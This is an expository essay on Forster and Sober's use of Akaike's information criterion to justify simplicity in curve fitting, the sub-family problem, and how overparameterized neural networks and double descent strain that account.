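# Forster and Sober on curve fitting, Akaike's criterion and why deep networks generalize

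## Forster and Sober's answer to the curve-fitting problem

The curve-fitting problem is the question of which curve to draw through noisy data, and why simplicity should count as well as closeness to the data. It is a practical problem for statisticians, and philosophers of science have treated it as a small, precise version of the larger question of why scientists prefer simple theories and whether they are justified in doing so. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered an answer in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), based on a theorem the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. They argued that simpler theories often predict better because complicated ones fit more of the noise. They measure complexity by the number of adjustable parameters. Deep neural networks are a hard case for this account because they have vast numbers of parameters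 and often fit their data perfectly, yet still predict well.

Suppose an engineer measures the length of a metal bar at ten temperatures. Each reading is the true length plus a small random error, called noise, so the points lie near a straight line but not exactly on it. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients and can pass through all ten points exactly, but it may swing up and down between them. Nearly every scientist would draw the line, even though the bumpy curve fits the data more closely. The data seem to bear only on how closely a curve fits, so on the traditional view, as Forster and Sober describe it, they do not indicate the form of the curve at all. On that view, scientists have to choose the form using prior probabilities, a background theory, or simplicity valued for its own sake.

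Forster and Sober base their own answer on what happens when more data arrive. The points that the engineer uses to choose a curve are the training data, and later points from the same source are new data. A curve can match the training data closely by following accidents, or noise, that will not recur. *Simplicity in Model Selection* (Norton, 2021) gives an everyday example in which a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about noon is off by a few minutes each day. The hypothesis that it cycles through exactly those three times fits perfectly, but nobody would rely on it to predict the fourth day's arrival. Overfitting is fitting the noise in this way, so that predictions of new data get worse.

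How much overfitting can happen depends on which curves are available. A family of curves, which statisticians call a model, is the set of all curves that one formula yields as its adjustable parameters vary. The straight lines y = a + bx form a family with k = 2 adjustable parameters, and the parabolas form one with k = 3. A neural network is also a family in this sense. Its formula has very many parameters, often billions, and turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Engineers fit it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training data.

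### Akaike's estimate

In their 1994 argument, Forster and Sober judge a family of curves by its predictive accuracy, which they define without any appeal to taste. They find the family's best-fitting curve, the member that makes the training data most probable, and score it without refitting on a second data set from the same source. Because one trial could go well or badly by luck, they imagine repeating the whole procedure with a fresh pair of data sets each time, and define predictive accuracy as the average score. Each score is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the curve, together with its noise, gives to the data) divided by the number of data points, so that large and small data sets compare fairly.

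Nobody can carry out this averaging, because it requires endless data from a source that is unknown. Akaike's theorem supplies an estimate from the single data set in hand. Under certain conditions on the noise and the amount of data,

estimated predictive accuracy = (log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k) / N,

where N is the number of data points. This is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, and a higher value is better. The estimate is unbiased: over many data sets its errors average out to zero.

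Norton uses a coin to explain why the correction is exactly k. Suppose we toss a coin many times and estimate its chance of heads, the only parameter in this family, by the share of heads observed. On those tosses, the estimate has a higher log-likelihood than the true chance, by half a unit on average, because it fits the random variation in that sample. On fresh tosses, it does worse than the true chance by the same average amount. The fit to the training data therefore overstates the fit to new data by one unit on average. Norton then divides the tosses into several batches, each with its own unknown chance of heads. Each batch adds one parameter and one unit of overstatement, so with k parameters the overstatement is k.

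When the noise follows the bell curve and its variance is known, the criterion takes a form that needs only arithmetic. The log-likelihood is then a constant minus the sum of squared distances between curve and data, divided by twice the variance. Multiplying through gives

score = least sum of squares + 2k × (noise variance),

and now a lower score is better. Suppose the noise variance is 1. The best straight line leaves a sum of squares of 22, and the best parabola leaves 20.5. The parabola is closer to the data, as it must be, since the parabolas include the lines as a special case. But the line scores 22 + 4 = 26 and the parabola 20.5 + 6 = 26.5, so AIC selects the line. Had the best parabola left only 19, its score would have been 25 and AIC would have selected it.

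An extra parameter thus has to lower the sum of squares by more than twice the noise variance to be worth adding. If the truth is a straight line, moving to parabolas lowers the sum by the noise variance on average, through noise alone, and by more than twice that about one time in six. The criterion will therefore sometimes pick the wrong family, and a half-point gap like the one between 26 and 26.5 is weak evidence. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, point out that the score can vary from one data set to the next by more than the families differ in their average scores. Unbiasedness alone does not make a single estimate close to the truth. They think the method can be justified instead by its expected performance against rival methods.

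In Forster and Sober's argument, simplicity is a property of families of curves, not of single curves. The line y = 3 + 2x has no adjustable parameters, and neither does a degree-nine polynomial with all its coefficients specified. Each is a family with one member and k = 0, so AIC ranks them by fit alone. People may find the line smoother or easier to state, but the theorem has no term for either quality.

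For Forster and Sober, simplicity matters only as a sign of predictive accuracy. Their derivation doesn't assume that nature is simple. It includes k because, in the cases the theorem covers, k equals the amount by which a family's fit to the training data overstates its predictive accuracy. Norton goes further than the 1994 paper. He 

argues that simplicity is an interpretation readers place on a correction term, and that the result depends on background assumptions, above all that the true curve lies in the family being tested. He notes that some versions of the derivation weaken that assumption. Even without it, his conclusion holds that the argument gives no reason to care about k where k no longer measures the overstatement.

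### Copernicus, and how far the theorem reaches

Forster and Sober meant their answer to apply beyond fitting curves to points. Their most ambitious example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Both systems built planetary motions out of circles moving on circles, and every circle adds adjustable parameters such as its radius. If the Copernican system has five fewer circles, with four parameters each, it has twenty fewer parameters. AIC subtracts the number of parameters, k, from the log-likelihood, so the Ptolemaic system would need a log-likelihood more than twenty units higher to score better. It would have to make the recorded observations more than e^20 (about 485 million) times as probable. On this reading, to complain that Ptolemy's system was needlessly complicated is to forecast that it would predict worse.

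Few philosophers now accept that extension. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a preprint of October 2025, reports a consensus that the statistics of model selection has only limited lessons for scientific theory choice in general, and cites Kieseppä, Myrvold and Harper, and Norton for it. Norton calls the step to Copernicus "an overreach" because AIC solves one specific problem, finding a true relation in data that contain random error, and the appeal of Copernican astronomy does not essentially depend on random error. Norton seems right about the appeal, but the calculation is still meaningful. Astronomers' sightings did contain errors, and one can ask which system would better predict further sightings of the same planets, though that is a smaller question than the one that divided Copernicans from Ptolemaics.

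In 1997, Kieseppä raised a worry about how parameters are counted. Trivially rewriting a formula can change the number of parameters. For example, y = (a + b)x has two adjustable parameters but describes the same lines as y = cx, which has one. Forster has answered objections of this type by pointing out that k is the dimension of the family, the number of independent ways in which its curves can vary, and that a change of notation doesn't affect it. This reply works for lines and polynomials, and it shows that "number of adjustable parameters" was shorthand for the dimension of the family.

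Myrvold and Harper raise what is probably the most important doubt. In the theorem, predictive accuracy means accuracy on repetitions of the same experiment, which doesn't guarantee accuracy in new circumstances. In one of their examples, the data come from a curve with a single hump, with inputs between −1 and 1, and the candidate families are sums of waves. A family with five parameters tends to fit well in that range. But all the waves repeat every two units, so the fitted curve has a second full peak at 2, where the true curve has fallen almost to zero.

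Their other example is Kepler's harmonic law, that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun. A polynomial of degree four can fit the values for the six planets known in Kepler's day even more closely. If all future data are further measurements of those six planets, the polynomial has the higher predictive accuracy, but nobody should trust it for a planet at some distance in between. Myrvold and Harper think Newton's use of Kepler's law supports it there. Each planet's orbit yields an estimate of the acceleration toward the Sun at any chosen distance, and at seven times the Earth's distance the six estimates agree to within one per cent. The polynomial's coefficients measure nothing of this kind. The objection does not refute Akaike's theorem, but it shows a limit on where the theorem applies, since "new data" in the 1994 argument always means more data from the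 same source.

### The sub-family problem

Forster and Sober themselves raised a further difficulty within their account. The best parabola scored 26.5 and lost to the line, which scored 26. But we can define a new family whose only member is that parabola, with its three coefficients fixed at their fitted values. This family has nothing adjustable, so k falls to zero and the score falls to 20.5, well below the line's. The same trick works for a polynomial that passes through every point, which then scores zero, and no rival can beat that. Simplicity then has no weight, and AIC selects the curve it was supposed to rule out.

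Freezing three coefficients at their best values is still a way of adjusting three coefficients, and the new family should be penalized for it. But the k in the formula is the dimension of the family, and a one-member family has dimension zero, so it receives no penalty. By Akaike's theorem, the score of any fixed family is also unbiased. Any solution must therefore explain why this particular score should not be trusted.

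In their 1994 explanation, Forster and Sober distinguish statistical bias from epistemic bias. If someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, tosses a fair coin, and adds ten kilograms to the reading for heads or subtracts ten for tails, the errors cancel over many repetitions, so the procedure is statistically unbiased. But someone who reads seven kilograms, sees heads and writes down seventeen knows that this estimate is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate epistemically biased, and argue that the frozen curve's score is biased in this way.

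Forster and Sober show this by splitting the error in an AIC score into three parts, one of which, the sub-family error, can be described geometrically. They treat curves as points in a space where curves nearer to the true curve predict better. One arrow runs from the true curve to the curve that best fits the data within some very large family, and another runs from the true curve to the most accurate member of the family being tested. The sub-family error is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed family, noise is as likely to push the best-fitting curve one way as another, so the error averages out to zero. When a family has few parameters and lies close to the data, the two arrows end close together, so the cosine is near one and the score is too good.

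Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, accept most of this but argue that it also casts doubt on families that deserve their scores. Suppose a physical theory predicted one exact cubic before anyone collected data, and that cubic then turned out to be the best-fitting one. The family containing only that cubic also has no adjustable parameters and lies close to the data, so by the 1994 reasoning we should distrust its score. Yet the match would be very strong evidence for the theory.

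They say the difference lies in the procedure that produced the candidate. With other data, the theorist would still have tested the same cubic, but the person who freezes curves would have frozen a different one. So the score of a frozen curve should be judged by the average error of the whole routine of fitting, freezing and scoring on the same data. A cubic has four coefficients, so freezing the best-fitting one raises log-likelihood minus k by exactly four. This whole gain is error, because freezing does not raise predictive accuracy on average. The predictive accuracy of the cubic family is by definition the average accuracy of its best-fitting curve.

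A simulation by Fatollahi and Alishahi confirms this. They generated ten million data sets of 100 points each from a polynomial of degree five, froze the best-fitting cubic in each, and found an average sub-family error of 3.9991. They also scored one cubic fixed in advance and chosen to lie close to the truth. In the data sets where it fell near the best-fitting cubic, its score was too high by only 0.43 on average. As they restricted the selection to closer matches, this error approached a value just under one, while the fixed curve's lead over the cubic family approached four, so about three units of the lead were not due to error.

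They conclude from this that a family belongs on the list of candidates only if there is a reason to consider it that does not depend on the current data. Freezing a curve and padding the list both break this rule. Every family's score is partly luck, and the family with the best score tends to be a lucky one, so its score is too high on average. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. In the extreme case, someone who lists every possible cubic as its own one-member family ends up choosing the frozen curve again, even though they did not use the data to build it.

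Sterkenburg reaches a similar answer with a simpler argument. He discusses a related method from machine learning theory and credits the parallel point about AIC to Kieseppä. Guarantees of this sort are statements, made before sampling, about what will probably happen, and they cover only families chosen before sampling, not one built afterwards from the results. He writes that seeing a paradox here "reveals a misunderstanding of frequentist guarantees", though he grants that such guarantees can be counter-intuitive and even of restricted use. His condition is weaker than Fatollahi and Alishahi's because it concerns only timing. A list of a million pointless families drawn up in advance would satisfy it, and the best AIC score on that list would still be inflated.

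Either answer blocks the trick, but under both, AIC can only compare the families on a list that has to come from somewhere else, and the quality of the result depends on that list. Sterkenburg accepts that guarantees of this type don't support an absolute preference for lines over parabolas, only a preference relative to a prior choice of families. Norton makes the same complaint more harshly, objecting that nothing in the formula distinguishes a simple family from one contrived to look simple. The data can therefore do more to settle the form of a curve than the traditional view allowed, but only after someone has used background knowledge to decide which forms to consider.

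Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them as evidence comes in, have a different complaint. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, hold that science also aims to infer the most probable theory, which is not always the one that predicts best. They propose measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest message that states a theory and then uses it to encode the data. In a test they report on 1,000 data sets of ten points each, polynomials chosen by AIC had a median squared prediction error of 0.80, compared with 0.12 for the message-length method. The test puts AIC at a disadvantage, because Akaike's derivation assumes far more than ten points and statisticians have a corrected AIC for small samples. But more data do not always help. If someone measures each of many objects just twice, each new object adds another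 unknown as well as two readings, and the best-fitting estimate of the noise variance approaches half the true value as the number of objects grows.

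## What the mathematics says when parameters outnumber data

Akaike's theorem assumes that the amount of data per parameter grows, which doesn't happen when someone measures each object only twice. In an appendix to their 1994 paper, Forster and Sober list the proof's assumptions. Old and new data must come from the same source. The estimated parameters must be asymptotically normal, which means that in many repetitions with large samples they would scatter around the best values in a bell curve. There must also be enough data for each parameter to make the bell curve an accurate approximation.

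An overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than data points. Old and new data can still share a source, but the other two conditions fail. A bell curve needs a centre, and here no single setting of the parameters is best, because infinitely many settings interpolate the training data, meaning that they fit every point exactly. Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, conclude that classical AIC is ill-defined in this case. If the noise variance is unknown, an exact fit makes its estimate zero and the log-likelihood infinite. If the variance is known, AIC can still be calculated, but every family that can interpolate fits the data equally well. AIC therefore ranks these families by k alone and puts the smallest first, which is the worst of them in the regressions below.

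Forster and Sober exclude this case in footnote 9, where they assume more data than parameters so that one best curve exists. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an overparameterized model and can't be refuted by one. But in footnote 11 they say that neural networks face the same overfitting problem, and they cite Moody and Murata and colleagues on extending AIC to networks. An overparameterized model can refute the broader expectation in that footnote that extra parameters will make a network predict worse.

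Neural networks break the bell-curve condition even when data are plentiful. For example, the network y = a·tanh(bx), which has one hidden unit, gives a flat line at zero whenever a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other. If that line is the true relation, no amount of data will make the estimates settle around one pair of values. Statisticians call a family regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the likelihood curves downward in every direction from its peak, and singular otherwise. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) classifies every model with hierarchical layers as singular and notes that AIC assumes regularity.

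### One observation and two weights

The smallest overparameterized model has two weights and is fitted to one observation. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and the output is 5. The weights (1, 2) fit exactly, since 1 + 4 = 5, and so do the weights (5, 0). Both pairs belong to the same family, with k = 2, and have the same AIC score. But at the new input (1, 0), the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

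Gradient descent that starts from zero always finds (1, 2). Each step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the second weight moves twice as far as the first, and the path runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 2). This is the minimum-norm solution, meaning that its squared weights have the smallest sum of any settings that fit the data exactly (5, compared with 25 for (5, 0)). A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit equally well. In this example the inductive bias determines the prediction, but AIC has no term for it.

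If we measure simplicity by the norm of the weights instead of by k, it depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the second input was a length in millimetres and someone converts it to centimetres, so that 2 becomes 0.2. The minimum-norm weights are now about (4.81, 0.96), and the prediction at (1, 0) rises from 1 to 4.81, although only the units have changed and k is still 2. Forster could answer Kieseppä by pointing out that a change of notation doesn't alter the dimension of a family, but the norm can't be defended this way. A preference for small weights amounts to an assumption about which inputs matter, and the choice of units is part of that assumption.

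### Double descent in linear regression

Double descent is the pattern in which, as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and falls again. The threshold is the smallest model size that can fit the training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the curve exactly for a simple regression. The output is a weighted sum of D features plus noise of variance s, and the features are independent draws from a bell curve. An analyst with N data points uses k of the features, taking the ordinary least-squares fit when k is at most N and the minimum-norm solution when k is larger.

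Even a perfect predictor would have error s on a new reading. Fitting the noise in the training data adds

s·k / (N − k − 1) below the threshold, and s·N / (k − N − 1) above it.

With 100 data points, this extra error is about 1s at 50 features and 10s at 90. Its average is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features, then falls to 11s at 110, 1s at 200 and 0.11s at 1,000. Noise therefore adds no more error to a regression with 1,000 features than to one with ten.

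At the threshold, exactly one setting of the weights fits every point, including the noise. Some combinations of features hardly vary across the training points, so fitting the noise along them takes very large weights, which cause large prediction errors wherever those combinations do vary. When features far outnumber points, there are many ways to fit the noise, and the minimum-norm solution uses a little of each.

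Keeping the weights small also adds error. N data points fix the weights in only N directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets them to zero in every other direction. If b is the sum of the squared true weights of the features in use, this shrinkage adds b(1 − N/k) to the error, an amount that grows with k. Features the analyst leaves out act as further noise, and the formula adds their squared weights to s.

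Whether the total still falls depends on how the analyst chooses features. If the choice is random, the total falls all the way from the threshold to k = D, because every added feature turns some apparent noise back into signal. The error at k = D is then the lowest on the curve if the signal-to-noise ratio (the sum of all the squared weights divided by s) exceeds D/(D − N − 1). In an example that Belkin and colleagues plot, with 100 features, 40 data points, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all of them. An error of 0.67 is the lowest that random selection can reach in this example, and it is still far above the noise variance.

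If the model already contains all the useful features and the extra ones are irrelevant, the error may not keep falling. With N = 100 and b = 4s, the total error reaches a minimum of about 4s near k = 202 and then rises toward 5s, the error from always predicting zero.

The classical advice to keep k small applies again when the analyst knows which features matter most. Belkin and colleagues also consider adding features in order of importance, with squared weights that fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formula then gives the lowest error, about 0.12, at 14 features, compared with 0.67 for all 100. AIC has always required someone to supply a good list of families, and the advantage of large models in the second descent is clearest when nobody can.

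The result has two limits. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) introduces the theorem using independent features of equal variance, which are white noise, and acknowledges that such features are often not useful in practice. The peak also depends on fitting without regularization. Belkin and colleagues report that Hastie and colleagues removed it by adding a penalty on large weights and tuning its strength. The pattern also occurs outside deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model and traces it to work by Opper some three decades before 2019.

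### A peak without noise

In *Double Descent* (2026), the mathematician Nick Trefethen produces the same shape with polynomials. He samples tanh(10x), a smooth step from −1 to 1, at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100. The error, which is the largest gap anywhere between polynomial and curve, falls at first, then rises as the polynomials start to swing wildly between the sample points near the two ends. At degree 50, there are 51 coefficients for 51 points, and the error exceeds ten million. It falls again from degree 50 to degree 58.

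Trefethen's samples are exact values of the function, and he says the peak has nothing to do with rounding errors, so there is no noise to overfit. This bears on Forster and Sober's claim that simplicity matters only when the data contain error. Their formula implies the same thing, since its penalty, 2k times the noise variance, vanishes when the variance is zero. AIC then ranks polynomials by fit alone, so it puts the one of degree 50 ahead of every simpler one and ties it with every larger one, although a polynomial of modest degree is far closer to the true curve.

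Forster and Sober could reply that no polynomial equals tanh(10x), and that this misfit is a kind of error. The regression formula gives the reply some support, because omitted features have exactly the same effect in it as noise. Belkin and colleagues also analyse a regression on waves without noise, and its error still grows without bound as k approaches N from above. But the reply stretches "error" beyond mistakes of observation, and someone who knew every measurement was perfect would still have a reason to avoid degree 50.

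The second descent in Trefethen's example depends on how his software chooses among the exact fits. It discards directions that the data barely constrain and takes a small-norm solution in the rest. The resulting fit avoids wild swings but is not very accurate, and its error does not go to zero as the degree rises. Penalizing the higher-degree terms improves the fit, though Trefethen says that more targeted methods would do better on such a simple problem.

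### Old inputs and new inputs

The polynomial of degree 50 makes no error at the 51 sample points. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that much of the conflict between textbook statistics and double descent arises because statisticians traditionally asked how well a fitted curve would predict fresh readings at the old inputs, while machine learning researchers ask how well it predicts at new inputs.

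All interpolating models have the same expected error at the old inputs, whatever their size and however they were trained. Each passes through the old reading, which was off by one draw of the noise, and the fresh reading is off by another, so the expected squared gap is s + s = 2s per point, where s is the noise variance. A second descent therefore cannot occur at the old inputs. In Curth's regression with 100 training points, the error at old inputs stays flat beyond the threshold while the error at new inputs falls.

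Akaike's formula gives the same result if N replaces k. The sum of squares is zero and the penalty is 2N × s, or 2s per point. With k = 1,000 and N = 100, the unaltered formula would give 20s per point. The replacement is natural because a family's curves can vary in at most N independent ways at N inputs, however many parameters the family has. Forster's reading of k as a dimension therefore still holds here, if we count the dimension only at the data's inputs.

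The formula goes wrong at new inputs well before the threshold. With 100 data points and five features, fitting the noise adds 0.05s at old inputs and 0.053s at new ones, a negligible difference. With 90 features, it adds 0.9s at old inputs and 10s at new ones. Forster and Sober's condition of enough data per parameter protects against this problem.

Curth gives a simpler example of the difference, which also bears on the claim about error. A nearest-neighbour method predicts by averaging the outputs of the training points closest to a given input. When the data contain no noise, copying the single closest point gives perfect predictions at the old inputs. At new inputs, averaging over several neighbours does better in her simulation, because a small group can surround a new input that no single training point matches. Averaging over more neighbours is the simpler method, so simplicity helps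 here even without noise to filter out.

Interpolation can be harmless when a model behaves differently at training inputs than at new ones. Curth borrows the phrase "spiked-smooth" for a curve that spikes narrowly to reach each noisy training point and stays smooth everywhere else. New inputs rarely land on a spike. But if a survey records age only in broad bands, new inputs often match training inputs, and the spikes can make predictions worse. Curth also objects to the popular term "benign overfitting", since overfitting already means that predictions suffer.

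### Replacing k

Some researchers still set k to the total number of trainable parameters. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of ways to predict how well a network will generalize, computes AIC this way. Most attempts to repair AIC begin by replacing that count.

Moody, whom Forster and Sober cite in footnote 11, proposed an effective number of parameters that depends on the curvature of the error surface. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, point out that calculating it often requires a large matrix of second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable for large networks. They use a different count, due to Ye, which measures how much the fitted value at each point changes per unit change in the observed output there when the model is refitted, and adds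 up these responses over all points. For a straight line the total is 2. Ye's count proved more stable than estimates from cross-validation (repeatedly fitting part of the data and testing on the rest), but their networks were tiny, with 26 parameters and 200 observations in one simulation. The count is also no help beyond the threshold, because an interpolating model fits every observation exactly. Each fitted value therefore changes by as much as its observation, and the total is always N.

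In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) avoid this by counting parameters separately at new inputs. In many methods, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. They square those weights, add them up, average over the inputs of interest and multiply by N, the number of training points. An average over ten neighbours then counts as N/10 parameters, and an ordinary regression with k features counts as k at its training inputs. For the regression that Belkin and colleagues analysed, with N = 100, the count at new inputs is about 101 for k = 200 and about 11 for k = 1,000, while the count at the training inputs stays at 100.

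Curth and colleagues also prove that the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to compressing the k features into N combinations, without using the outputs, and then fitting N weights. Past the threshold, extra features improve the combinations but don't change the number of fitted weights. They repeated the regression, decision-tree and boosting experiments of Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, who coined the term double descent. When they plotted error against the new count, all three curves had the familiar U shape.

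This is the most convincing of the repairs for regression, though the agreement partly follows from how the count is defined. Up to a constant, the count is the error due to noise, so it has to track that part of the total error, and it leaves out the error from shrinkage. It keeps the idea that complexity causes overfitting by measuring complexity through its effect on predictions, whereas k can be read off a formula before anyone sees data. Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks for later, and Curth reports that subsequent work found the same drop between old and new inputs in neural networks that interpolate harmlessly.

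Sumio Watanabe's criterion, WAIC, deals with singular families. He proposed it in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). Instead of one best setting, it uses a whole cloud of parameter settings, weighted by their prior probability and their fit. For each data point, one computes how much the log-likelihood varies across the cloud, and the sum V of these variances takes the place of k:

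estimated loss on new data = training loss + V / N,

where loss is minus the log-likelihood per data point. In a regular family V comes close to k and WAIC agrees with AIC. In the network y = a·tanh(bx) with a = 0, changing b alters no prediction, so that direction adds nothing to V. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) states the guarantee: as N grows, the average error of the estimate shrinks faster than 1/N.

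That guarantee still assumes a fixed family and ever more data, so it fixes the problem with the bell-curve condition but not the shortage of data. The variances themselves may still be useful when data are short. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*, report a result of Okuno and Yano that the variances capture the gap between training and test error even in some overparameterized models. For large networks, however, drawing the cloud of settings takes too much computation.

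Chen and colleagues start from the Gibbs algorithm, a learning method whose average gap between training and test error is known exactly at any ratio of parameters to data. The algorithm picks parameter settings at random, with higher probability for those that fit better. The average gap is proportional to a measure of how strongly the chosen setting depends on the particular training data. Replacing k/N with that measure gives a new AIC, which reduces to the old one when data are plentiful. In experiments with 200 data points, the new AIC showed double descent. But the measure depends on the unknown source of the data. In practice, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from held-out data, although Akaike's method was attractive because it needed none.

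They put more work into a successor to BIC, a rival criterion that scores a family by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. Their version favoured large models where classical BIC and Watanabe's variant, from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), did not. But it showed no peak at the threshold, so the family that makes the data most probable need not be the one that predicts best. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) also builds on BIC, for models that fit the data exactly, and the same question applies of whether its criterion measures how well a family predicts.

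In the largest recent test, Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks, the largest with about 134 million parameters, to evaluate a criterion that Takeuchi published in 1976. The criterion replaces k with a penalty that compares the curvature of the loss with the variability of its gradients across data points. This penalty equals k when the true curve lies in the family. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the criterion should work for very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training, because such a network behaves almost like a linear regression and training leads to a single solution. In experiments close to that condition, the penalty correlated well with the gap between training and test error. The correlation disappeared in experiments further from it, where networks learned new features as they trained. The researchers estimated the penalty from validation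 data and had to approximate it, because the exact calculation for even a small image network would take about 200 terabytes of memory.

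## What experiments on networks show, and whether simplicity explains it

No replacement for k has yet worked reliably for networks that learn new features as they train, so most of what researchers know about such networks comes from experiments. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known one. The researchers trained several networks on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, keeping their size and the training settings the same. The table gives the share of images that each network labelled correctly.

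| Network | Parameters | True labels: training images / new images | Random labels: training images / new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy on new images fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels.

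AIC gives the two runs about the same score. In both, the small Inception network fits its data perfectly, so the log-likelihood is close to zero and the score is about −1,649,402/50,000, or −33 per image. Guessing at random has no adjustable parameters and scores −2.3 per image. AIC would therefore rank guessing above a network that labels 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. This counts against the expectation in Forster and Sober's footnote 11, but not against Akaike's theorem.

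### Whether the networks secretly use a small family

A defender of the 1994 account could reply that the number of parameters exaggerates the size of the family, because gradient descent may reach only a few of the functions that a network can express, and only those functions count. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the experiments with random labels rule out this reply. If training could reach only a small family, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels.

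The experiment doesn't show that training uses the whole family on real photographs, where it may well reach only a few special functions. But defining a family as whatever training reached after seeing the labels repeats the trick of freezing the best-fitting curve.

Another reply is that regularizers, the techniques engineers use to restrain overfitting, shrink the family. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without them and found that regularizers improve predictions, but most of the accuracy remains without them. With random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the small Inception network labelled 89.05 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 85.75 per cent without either. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further without regularizers, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but guessing there would achieve 0.1 per cent. In most cases, networks trained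 with regularizers still fitted random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay did not.

Zhang and colleagues prove that even a small network can produce any outputs on a given set of inputs. One hidden layer and 2N + d weights are enough for N inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, this comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

### Double descent in trained networks

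In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained networks of many sizes on 4,000 handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer, and each extra hidden unit added 795 parameters. Each image had ten outputs, so there were 40,000 numbers to fit, and a network with about 50 hidden units has that many parameters. The error on new digits peaked near that size and fell again as the networks grew.

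The choice of starting weights might have affected the shape of the curve. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that the training error would fall steadily with size. Above it, they started from random weights. When they used random starts throughout, the results varied more, but the double descent was still visible.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended this work to modern image networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied layer width, training time and the share of training labels they deliberately made wrong. Error on new images peaked at widths where a network could only just fit its training data, and the peak was higher when more labels were wrong. The error of a large network of fixed width could also fall, rise and fall again as training continued. At widths near the peak, adding training data sometimes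 made predictions worse, because fitting more data takes a larger network.

The peak is higher when more labels are wrong, as Forster and Sober would have expected, since they blame overfitting on noise. But k can't explain a rise and fall during training, because it stays the same throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues instead locate the threshold by the largest number of data points that the whole training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The ImageNet result also counts against locating the threshold by k. Belkin and colleagues used the rule that worked for the digits to estimate that fitting ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, yet the network that fitted 95 per cent of its random labels has about 24 million. Getting a label right is easier than matching every output exactly, so the threshold depends on what counts as a fit.

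Researchers disagree about how much the peak matters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that there is little evidence that double descent and several similar puzzles occur in real applications. Belkin and colleagues had already observed that engineers usually stop training when predictions stop improving, which hides the peak. Even if the peak never appears in practice, the problem for the 1994 account remains, because very large networks still predict well after fitting their data exactly.

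### The preference for simple functions

Belkin and colleagues propose that larger networks predict better beyond the threshold because a larger family contains smoother functions among its exact fits, and training tends to find them. They illustrate this with ten data points and a network whose first layer is random and fixed. With 40 hidden units, the curve through the points is jagged and the norm of the weights, adjusted for network size, is about 695. With 4,000 units, the curve is much smoother and the adjusted norm is about 159. They call choosing the smoothest exact fit a form of Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer the simplest explanation. The 2022 review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* also attributes double descent to an inductive bias that nobody deliberately built in.

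A small norm is at best a rough guide to how well a solution predicts new data. When Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm method, the norm was about 220 and the error on new digits was 1.2 per cent. After they filtered the images to pick out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6 per cent.

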